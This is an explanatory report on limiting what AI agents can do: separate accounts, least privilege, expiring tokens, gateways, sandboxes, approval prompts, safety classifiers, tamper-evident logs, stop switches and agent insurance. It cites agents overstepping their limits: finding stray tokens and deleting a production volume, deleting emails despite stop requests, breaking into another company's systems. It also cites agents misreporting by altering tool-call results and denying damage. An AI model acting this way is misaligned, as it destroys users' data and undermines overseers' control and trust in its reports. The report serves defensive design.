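Most of the losses described so far could happen only because a credential allowed them, whether the cause was a mistake, planted text or a stolen token. A company can therefore prevent many of them by limiting what credentials allow, even if it can't predict the cause. The administrator who sets up an agent has to decide whose account it uses, what that account may do and for how long, where to keep the keys, and which machines and networks the agent can reach.

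### A separate account for each agent

If an agent runs under an engineer's login, the company cannot restrict the agent without also restricting the engineer, and the logs may not show which of them deleted a database table. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), released by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and CISA, six agencies ask developers to give every agent its own identity with its own keys or certificates. They also recommend that companies keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and block any agent not on it.

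Giving an agent its own account limits the agent only if someone restricts that account's permissions. When many people share the agent, the account can also let them do things their own accounts don't allow. In a scenario from the joint guidance, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own account has permission.

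An agent may use its own access to do something for a person who isn't allowed to do it themselves. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. To prevent this, the target system has to check the rights of both the agent and the person asking, and allow only what both may do. Separate accounts for agents also take work to maintain, since somebody has to review each one and close it when the agent is retired.

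### Read-only access by default

A new account should start with read-only access, limited to the data its task needs. The target system then refuses every change, whatever the model produces. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, describes an agent with only read access as one that "cannot impact the database". That is slightly too strong, because a flood of badly written queries can slow a database until customers notice, a risk that Khoo and colleagues list separately. Read access also leaves the company exposed to leaks.

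The main drawback of read-only credentials is that the agent can find a fault but not repair it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends separate roles for reading and acting, so a second agent with a narrow write permission can carry out the repair. The second agent still needs some check on the repair the first one proposes, or it will carry out the first agent's mistakes.

### Limits on operation, resource and environment

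An administrator can limit a write permission to certain operations (restarting a server but not deleting it), certain resources (the web server but not the payment service) and certain environments (staging but not production). Each limit blocks actions that the others allow. For example, a token that works only in staging still lets the agent delete the staging server if the administrator hasn't also restricted the token's operations.

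Some permissions allow more than their names suggest. An agent that is allowed to start the shop's release job can do whatever the job's account can do, and an agent that is allowed to edit access rules can grant itself any permissions it lacks. PostgreSQL has no separate permission for adding a column to a table. Only an account with the owner's rights can alter the table's structure, and that account can also drop the table.

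Someone has to work out which permissions a job needs. The logs of earlier runs are a good place to start, but they leave out operations that the job needs only once a year. An agent whose permissions are based only on the logs will fail when it needs one of those operations.

### Tokens that expire

If a token expires after an hour, a thief who finds it in a file the next day cannot use it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. An agent can still do damage while its token is valid, and the PocketOS deletion took only seconds.

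Expiry also works only if the target system checks the token every time it is used. In another scenario from the joint guidance, a customer-support agent relies on stored results of its earlier permission checks. An attacker who has taken over one of the agent's components can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check.

A token that expires halfway through a database migration can leave some tables changed and others not, so its lifetime has to fit the job. The service that issues tokens also needs rules about when to issue new ones. If it gives the agent a new token on every request, a short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful but hardly restricts the agent.

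### No stored keys within reach

An agent whose token gives it limited access can still use a more powerful credential if it finds one, as some agents did with the planted password in the database tests by Kaya and colleagues. The company therefore has to scan the agent's files, scripts and settings for credentials before the agent starts. Deleting a credential from the current version of a file leaves it in the earlier versions that Git keeps, so the company should also cancel the credential.

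An organisation can also keep an agent from reaching its own token. A small program called a gateway, or broker, holds the token outside the agent's machine. The gateway checks each request the agent sends, adds the token and passes the request on. Project Navi, a small firm that responded to a US consultation on agent identity, proposed a similar design that puts an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in separate containers.

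A gateway prevents the agent from copying the token, but the agent can still do anything the gateway allows. Building a gateway also takes work, and some programs will not start without a password in their settings. For tests, giving those programs a throwaway password to a local database usually solves the problem.

### Production out of reach of development

The most reliable way to keep a development agent away from live data is to put production in a separate cloud account, with no network route from development and no credential that works in both. A command that names the production database by mistake then fails to connect. Some changes can still reach production through the release process, as structural changes do at Replit.

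The company has to pay for a second set of systems for staging and fill it with data. Copying real customer records into staging is easy but puts confidential data under looser rules. Invented records avoid that problem, but tests that use them miss some faults that appear only with real data. An engineer investigating such a fault may need temporary read access to production.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

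A sandbox restricts the programs an agent starts on a computer, for example by confining them to a container that holds a copy of one project folder. Such a container could have prevented the home-directory deletion that Docker describes, because the agent's command could not have reached the user's real files. But a sandbox does not protect systems the agent can reach over the network. If the sandbox contains a token for the live database, the agent can still empty that database.

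Khoo and colleagues recommend running agent-written code only in isolated environments (sandboxes) with network access blocked by default. This often breaks ordinary work at first, because the agent cannot download the packages it needs or open a file in another folder. Developers tend to respond by connecting more folders to the sandbox, and the agent can then delete the files in any folder they connect with write access.

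In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, Fortune reported that August. This is a good reason to limit where any agent can connect, usually with a list of approved addresses. Such a list stops an agent from contacting unknown servers, but it doesn't prevent misuse of approved addresses. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so an agent allowed to reach GitHub could send data to a stranger's repository. If a hosting company accepts status checks and deletions at the same address, a filter based only on addresses will allow both.

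### Permissions for repairing a staging deployment

Suppose the new version of the online shop crashes in staging because the database lacks a column. The agent has to read the logs, change the code, add the column and deploy the corrected version. It works in a sandbox containing a copy of the shop's repository, which the team has scanned for keys. Its account has these permissions:

| System | Allowed | Refused |
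|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Read the code and push to the agent's own branch | Push to `main` or change the repository's settings |
| Staging servers | Read logs, deploy a version and restart | Delete servers or disks, or change network rules |
| Staging database | Anything inside it, including dropping tables | Reach any other database |
| Production, backups and access rules | Nothing | Any reading or writing |
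| Outgoing connections | The code host, a package store and a gateway to the hosting company | All other addresses |

The permissions listed for the database are broad because a PostgreSQL account that can add a column to a table can also drop the table. The team accepts this because the staging database contains only invented records and a script can rebuild it in minutes. The gateway holds a one-hour token for staging, forwards only the listed operations and discards any token the agent supplies.

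At PocketOS, an agent hit a credential mismatch, searched for a token and sent a request to delete a production volume. With the shop's permissions, an agent could still hit a mismatch, and nothing in the table would stop it from looking for a workaround. Its search would probably fail, because the sandbox has no unrelated files and the team has scanned the repository. But scans can miss tokens, so the agent might still find an account-wide one.

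The agent's narrow account would no longer help, because the found token carries its own rights. The one-hour limit would not help either, because it applies only to the gateway's token. If the agent sent the deletion request straight to the hosting company, the connection would fail because the company's address is not on the list. If it used the gateway instead, the gateway would refuse because deleting a disk is not a listed operation. Even if a faulty gateway forwarded the request, it would attach the staging token, and the hosting company would refuse to delete a production volume.

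The network limit or the gateway therefore stops the sequence. If the shop had only narrowed the agent's own token and left the hosting company's address open, the agent would have deleted the volume with the token it found.

The agent could still wipe the staging database or push a branch with a destructive change that a reviewer later accepts into production. The team should also test the restrictions before relying on them. IMDA suggests doing this for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent, by attempting the disallowed actions. For the shop, that means using the agent's account to try to push to `main`, connect to production and delete a spare test disk.

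### What official and professional guidance recommends

The joint guidance is the most specific recent document on access. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, also has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) highlighted tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privileges when it released the list. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* describes tool misuse as an agent using legitimate tools in unsafe ways because of an ambiguous request or an injected instruction, so the category covers both accidents and attacks.

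OWASP also promotes a principle called least agency. Aikido, a security company, summarises it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for "safe, bounded tasks". Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, while least agency also limits how much it may do there without asking. Auth0, which sells identity software, says an agent should have its own managed identity and not borrow a user's session.

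IMDA makes a similar distinction between the actions an agent can take and its freedom to choose among them. In its framework, IMDA asks companies to consider, before they deploy an agent, whether it can write as well as read and whether its changes are reversible. It also recommends using several agents with narrow roles rather than a single "all-powerful" one. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, the technical controls include least privilege for tools, limited write access to databases and sandboxes for running code.

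IMDA's framework includes an example from Dayos, a business-software company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. The company sorted requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

- For about 60% of requests, such as password resets and requests for access, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
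- For about 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and waits for an engineer to approve the repair.
- For the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to security or permissions, the agent does nothing.

Keeping the agent away from production deployments removes one common cause of large outages. But Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful, because withdrawing access to a file does not make its contents secret again. The case study reports savings on software licences but no error rates, so it is better evidence that the arrangement is workable than that it is safe.

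The US standards institute NIST has mostly asked questions so far. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents inside companies. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will do, and how an agent should act on behalf of a person. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), has a summary of the comments and still lists the project as soliciting more.

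General principles are consistent across the documents, including minimum permissions and a clear identity for each agent, but there is less help with the details. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells companies to restrict privileges to the "narrowest possible level", but on some platforms that level still includes deletion. Its guidance doesn't explain how to work out the minimum when an engineer simply asks an agent to find and fix a fault. Booth and colleagues put this problem to the public.

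The joint guidance also advises companies to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, yet it recommends controls for system resets and the deletion of critical records. These recommendations can be consistent, because an agent given a harmless task may still take a dangerous action. But a company whose agents already repair live systems cannot tell from the guidance whether the listed controls are enough. The guidance includes denylists among its "hard constraints", although Kaya and colleagues got a disguised command past the denylist they tested every time.

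### The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* gives companies a procedure for choosing controls. It separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks that come with a particular capability, such as running code, managing files or making payments. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* notes that IMDA's framework refers readers to the GovTech framework for sample controls.

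Khoo and colleagues chose capabilities as the unit because lists of tools soon go out of date. Several search tools do the same job, while a single GitHub tool can both read code and change it. A company using the framework goes through these steps:

1. It lists the agent's capabilities and looks up the risks attached to them in a register, along with the baseline risks.
2. It scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood.
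3. It sets a minimum for both scores and drops the risks that fall below either one.
4. It applies the register's controls to the risks that remain, and considers whether the leftover risk is acceptable.

Risk 41 of the 46 in the draft register is the unintended overwriting or deletion of files or data. The register lists it under the capability of managing files and data, and it covers changes that nobody explicitly asked for or authorised. Giving this risk its own entry makes it harder for a company to treat an accidental deletion as a security breach and look only for an attacker.

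The register ranks controls in three levels: basic requirements, standard controls that companies should adopt or adapt, and best practices for high-risk systems. For unintended deletion, the basic requirement is versioning or delayed deletion in managed file storage. The standard controls include withholding write access unless it is strictly necessary and requiring human approval for destructive changes. Putting recovery first is sensible because a recoverable copy helps regardless of what caused the deletion. But the requirement as worded covers file storage and not databases, so it would not have applied to the kind of loss PocketOS suffered.

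Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to an invented agent called Vibe Coder, which builds web apps for people who cannot program and deploys them to staging. They give unintended deletion an impact of three and a likelihood of four. The invented company's minimum is three for both, so it has to apply the controls for that risk. If it had set the minimum impact at four, it would not have had to apply them.

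The impact score is only three because Vibe Coder deploys to staging and nobody uses the app in production. That is reasonable if staging and production are truly separate. The PocketOS agent was also working in staging, and scoring it the same way would have underestimated the damage. Companies should test the separation before they score the risk, or score it as if the agent could reach production.

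The capability labels are also broad. The label for managing files and data covers both reading and changing them, so an agent that can only read gets the same label as one that can overwrite everything. Only the scores distinguish the two, and these depend on the judgement of whoever fills in the form. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically. It is useful as a checklist, but there is no evidence that companies that follow it lose less data.

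### Blocked work and permanent exceptions

Engineers often object that narrow permissions stop agents from doing useful work, especially when nobody knows in advance which systems the agent will need for a repair. Each denied request interrupts somebody, and after enough interruptions an engineer may grant broad access temporarily and forget to remove it. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finances, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews that access only at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to approve payments.

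In database tests, Kaya and colleagues found that least privilege caused only a small loss of ordinary work. But the tasks were short and the researchers knew in advance what each one required, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended debugging. The objection is probably right for that kind of work.

A company can make limits less disruptive without removing them. It can grant broad permissions in a staging copy whose loss would do little harm, and keep permissions narrow in production. When an agent needs an exception, the permission can expire with the task, so nobody has to remember to remove it. The company should also record refused requests. If an agent requests the same harmless permission every day, the original list was too narrow, and adding that permission is safer than waiting for an engineer to give the agent an administrator's key.

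### Platforms with coarse tokens

If a platform doesn't offer narrow tokens, a company may still be able to divide its systems into separate accounts or projects, so that a wide token gives access to only one of them. A gateway can also limit operations by holding the wide token and forwarding only approved requests.

The gateway then becomes a valuable target, and a mistake in its rules can expose everything the token can access. A small company may reasonably decide not to build a gateway. It should then assume that any agent with the platform's token can delete everything in that account, so it should keep backups elsewhere and have a person make changes to production. When it next chooses a hosting company, it can ask whether a token for managing domains can also delete a disk.

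### Harm from permitted operations

Even when permissions are perfectly enforced, an agent can make mistakes using the access its job requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a system running, so it turns off security updates to avoid restarts. If the agent's job includes managing updates, its permissions will probably allow this.

A company can often replace a broad operation with a narrower one. Instead of letting its agent delete rows from the orders table, the shop could give it a function that archives orders more than seven years old, up to 500 a day. The function checks the age of each order itself, so the agent cannot archive last week's orders by mistake. If the dates in the database are wrong, the shop has to restore at most 500 orders for each day the fault goes unnoticed. The limit slows down a large clean-up, and an engineer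 has to write and maintain the function. That work is worthwhile for a task the agent repeats every night, but perhaps not for one it does once.

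## Approving, recording and stopping an agent's actions

Permissions can't ensure that an agent deletes the right orders, so a company may want a person to check which orders the agent has selected before the command runs. The company also needs a record of what the agent did and a way to stop it partway.

### How approval works

In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness lets the agent read and search files freely but asks the user for approval before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the user refuses, the command never reaches the target system. If the user chooses "don't ask again", the harness runs later commands of that kind without a prompt.

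The approval prompt shows the command, which may reveal little about its effect. For example, a user who sees only `terraform destroy` can't tell which database it will delete.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the harness records each approval with the session, tool and exact inputs it covers, so permission to send one email to Alice doesn't cover another recipient or a changed message.

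A user can instead tell the model in the conversation to ask for approval, with an instruction such as "check with me before you delete anything". This depends on the model following the instruction, because the harness will run a deletion that the model issues without asking. The user's reply is also just text, so the model has to judge whether a "go ahead" from an hour ago covers the next deletion.

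### The OpenClaw agent that deleted a safety director's emails

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost emails this way in February 2026. She had connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that she repeatedly told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the agent's processes.

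Yue says her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness summarises earlier messages to make room for new ones, and that the summary left out her instruction. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. If Yue is right, that inbox was too small to reveal the problem.

Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. She had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one. Tang and colleagues found that agents ignored instructions they had clearly received far more often than they lost them, so a better summary might not have saved her emails. A harness that held every deletion until she approved it would have protected them whether the agent lost her instruction or ignored it.

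Afterwards the agent apologised and said it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a message in the conversation, but it is still text that the model can disregard.

### Approval by habit

The main objection to approval prompts is that people accept them without reading them. Anthropic previously reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Researchers have to insert harmful commands to learn whether people notice them.

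Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command from an agent, using 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

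The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose production database is at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify moving users to its automated alternative. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a separate preregistered experiment in which people did better. When the harness asked them about each action, they still approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%). The two results can't be combined into one catch rate because the tasks and prompts differed.

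In the experiment's first randomised group, people who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who answered a prompt for each action. Only 16 people in that group wrote policies, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points. Broad rules are still common in practice. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

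Reviewers who check an agent's work can still miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. When they missed it, they were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not expose the defect, and others misread evidence of it. Showing reviewers more detail may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when the screen listed every step the agent had taken, with summaries in between.

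### Fewer prompts with more information

A company can require human approval only for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic's earlier study of tool calls classed 0.8% of them as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls would ask for approval about eight times, few enough that a person could consider each request carefully.

The harness first has to recognise those eight calls. This is easy if the agent deletes orders through a dedicated tool, but hard if it uses the shell, because a shell command can do almost anything. The company should therefore put destructive operations into their own tools and keep the credential for them out of the shell. Otherwise the agent can bypass the approval prompt by accident.

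*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts show more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be undone. For the online shop, a useful prompt might read "Delete 4,112 orders, 3,950 of them from this month. Last backup: 02:00." The database or the harness should calculate those numbers, because an agent that has confused production with staging will repeat the mistake in its description. The approval should cover only the change shown in the prompt. If the number of orders has risen to 9,000 by the time the command runs, the harness should ask for approval again.

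The same study suggests letting users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. If a developer refuses `git reset --hard`, the agent may look for another command that discards the same edits. A refusal that covers "anything that discards uncommitted work" would be more useful, although the harness would have to recognise every such command.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more dangers in plans.

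### Classifiers that screen routine actions

A company can also have a second model check each action. In August 2026, Anthropic made this approach, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Before most shell commands and other actions with outside effects, a classifier decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

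The classifier runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. In an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, compared with 0.4% for both checks together. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

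The share of dangerous actions that get through depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Dangerous cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous infrastructure requests | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The first three results are from Anthropic. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the fourth, from a stress test built around unclear permissions, so the 81% miss rate does not apply to ordinary work. Many of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. Anthropic's reason is that people can review such edits through version control. That makes sense for ordinary code, but if an automated job applies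 an infrastructure file as soon as it changes, the edit can do damage before anyone reviews it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's instructions to try to fix the problem, but no version it tried was a net improvement.

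In the tester study, the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked six that the classifier allowed. Adding those six would have raised the classifier's total from 937 to 943, so a tired reviewer adds almost nothing to it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This is sensible if, unlike in the tester study, such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to investigate.

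Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference, because users choose their mode and may choose differently for risky work.

### A second reviewer and Amazon's retail outages

A second person can catch problems that the first has stopped noticing. Amazon required peer review for production access after the Kiro outage, and the question of extra review came up again in March 2026 after a series of failures on its shopping site.

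The Financial Times reported that Amazon had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the worst, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon blamed the outage on a software deployment.

An internal Amazon document for a meeting about the failures originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions. Amazon may have wanted to hide the cause, or somebody may have corrected a mistaken draft, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

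Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and says its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. The point about its systems is fair, but "unrelated" is too strong, since by Amazon's own account the engineer acted on the tool's bad advice. Having a person between the AI and the live system did not prevent this outage.

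The accounts also conflict over what Amazon changed. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays the Financial Times's report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies adding any approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. According to CNBC, a senior vice president wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the shop. Both could be true if the friction applies to every deployment there, whether or not an engineer used AI.

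Amazon has published nothing that shows whether the extra scrutiny reduced outages. Reviewers can fall into the same habit as users. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". A second approver helps most when they check something independently, such as the list of resources a command will delete, instead of reading the first approver's summary.

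### Records the agent cannot change

After a loss, engineers need to know which commands ran, with what inputs and results, and who approved them. The harness can record all this because every tool call passes through it. It should send the records to a separate system where the agent's credentials don't allow it to alter them. An investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, cited by Hua and colleagues, found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

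Hua and colleagues also make later changes to the records detectable. After each tool call, the software calculates a short code (a hash) from the new record and the previous hash, so changing an old record would change every hash after it. The software signs the newest hash and sends it to the user, who can then prove it if somebody alters the earlier records. This adds less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call.

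Even a complete log doesn't show everything a command did. If an agent runs a script, the log may contain only the script's name and the word "done". Engineers also need the before-and-after comparison that Kaya and colleagues recommend, because some agents in their database study denied damage they had done.

The records also help settle who is responsible. If an engineer approved a deletion, the log should include what the approval prompt showed her. If she accepted a vague request after 80 similar ones, blaming her would leave the same prompt in place for the next engineer.

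A company may be able to recover only part of its losses from the agent's provider. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. A company that pays $200 a month could usually claim at most $2,400, however much its lost data was worth.

### Rate limits and stop switches

The agent at PocketOS deleted a production volume in nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to read the command and react. A limit on an agent's actions therefore has to take effect automatically, and it has to be based on the right measure. A cap of ten commands a minute would not have prevented the loss at PocketOS, because a single request deleted the volume.

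A cap on items, like the shop's daily limit on archived orders, works better when an agent repeats a small mistake. If an agent can delete only 20 emails an hour and goes wrong at midnight, it can delete at most 160 by eight in the morning. Without a limit, it might empty the inbox before anyone wakes up. The mail server should enforce the cap so that the agent cannot avoid it by using another tool.

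Typing "stop" into the conversation is unreliable, as Yue discovered, because it depends on the model reading the message and acting on it. A proper stop switch ends the agent's process and cancels its credentials. Staff need to be able to use it from a phone and should practise using it on a harmless task. The practice should include jobs the agent has started on other systems, since a deletion already queued at a cloud provider may continue after the agent has stopped.

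Stopping an agent can also do damage. If it is interrupted while moving customer records between two tables, some records can end up in both and others in neither. Running the move as one database transaction avoids this.

### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues propose a way to compensate users after an agent breaks a rule. The provider publishes a promise that software can check, such as "the agent emails only people on this list". It backs the promise with a deposit in a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds and pays out money by fixed rules.

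A user who believes that the agent broke the promise files a claim and pays a small deposit. The provider then has three days to hand over the agent's records. An independent verifier compares them with the stored hashes, then runs the rule on them. If the records show a violation, the contract pays the user a fixed amount. It also pays if the provider's records are missing or altered, so a payment doesn't by itself prove that the agent misbehaved.

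The researchers tested the rule checks on three existing benchmarks. The checks found at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained violations, and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the 298 that did not. The overall detection rate mostly reflects one benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, where the rate was 93%, compared with 18% in customer-service tasks. The customer-service rate was low largely because customers gave consent in ordinary conversation and the harness stored no separate record of it. When the researchers added a tool that asks for permission and records the answer, detection in those tasks rose to 60%.

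Hua and colleagues also considered nine real incidents, working from published accounts without rerunning the agents. The exercise therefore shows which promises might have applied, but not whether the system would have worked.

| Incident | Promise that might apply | What it would need, or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a production database | No destructive action without permission | The provider must have listed the database tool as destructive |
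| OpenClaw deleted Yue's emails | No destructive action without permission | A recorded consent and a dedicated deletion tool |
| A GPT-5.6 Sol agent deleted a user's home directory | No destructive action without permission | Can check approval of the shell command, but not which files it deletes |
| Alibaba's ROME agent opened an outside connection and mined cryptocurrency | No action outside the permitted scope | Misses both if they happen inside a shell command |
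| OpenAI agents passed messages through a software package store | No action outside the permitted scope | The promise must allow only reading, because the store itself was permitted |
| Bankrbot sent an attacker about $150,000 in tokens | Payment limits | A record of the recipient and amount |
| Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about $450,000 in tokens | Payment limits | A record of the recipient and amount |
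| An OpenAI agent uploaded a workbook to a public site | Approved recipients only | The upload's destination, which the current software cannot extract from code |
| An agent published an attack on a software maintainer | None | Whether a text is defamatory is a matter of judgement |

The shell is the system's most serious gap for companies worried about deleted data, because coding agents do much of their work there. The system can check that a user approved the exact command, but this offers little protection if the user could not tell what the command would delete. The system also relies on the provider having installed the recording software correctly and on the agent being unable to modify it.

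Hua and colleagues don't work out how large the payments should be, and each promise can trigger only one payment per session, however much the agent destroys. A provider that knows how to make its agent break a promise could also file claims in its own sessions and empty the fund before real victims apply.

A company that builds its own agent would gain little from the payments, because it would be insuring itself. It could still run the rule checks on each session's records as an alarm. The customer-service results suggest that recording consent separately would make that alarm much more sensitive.
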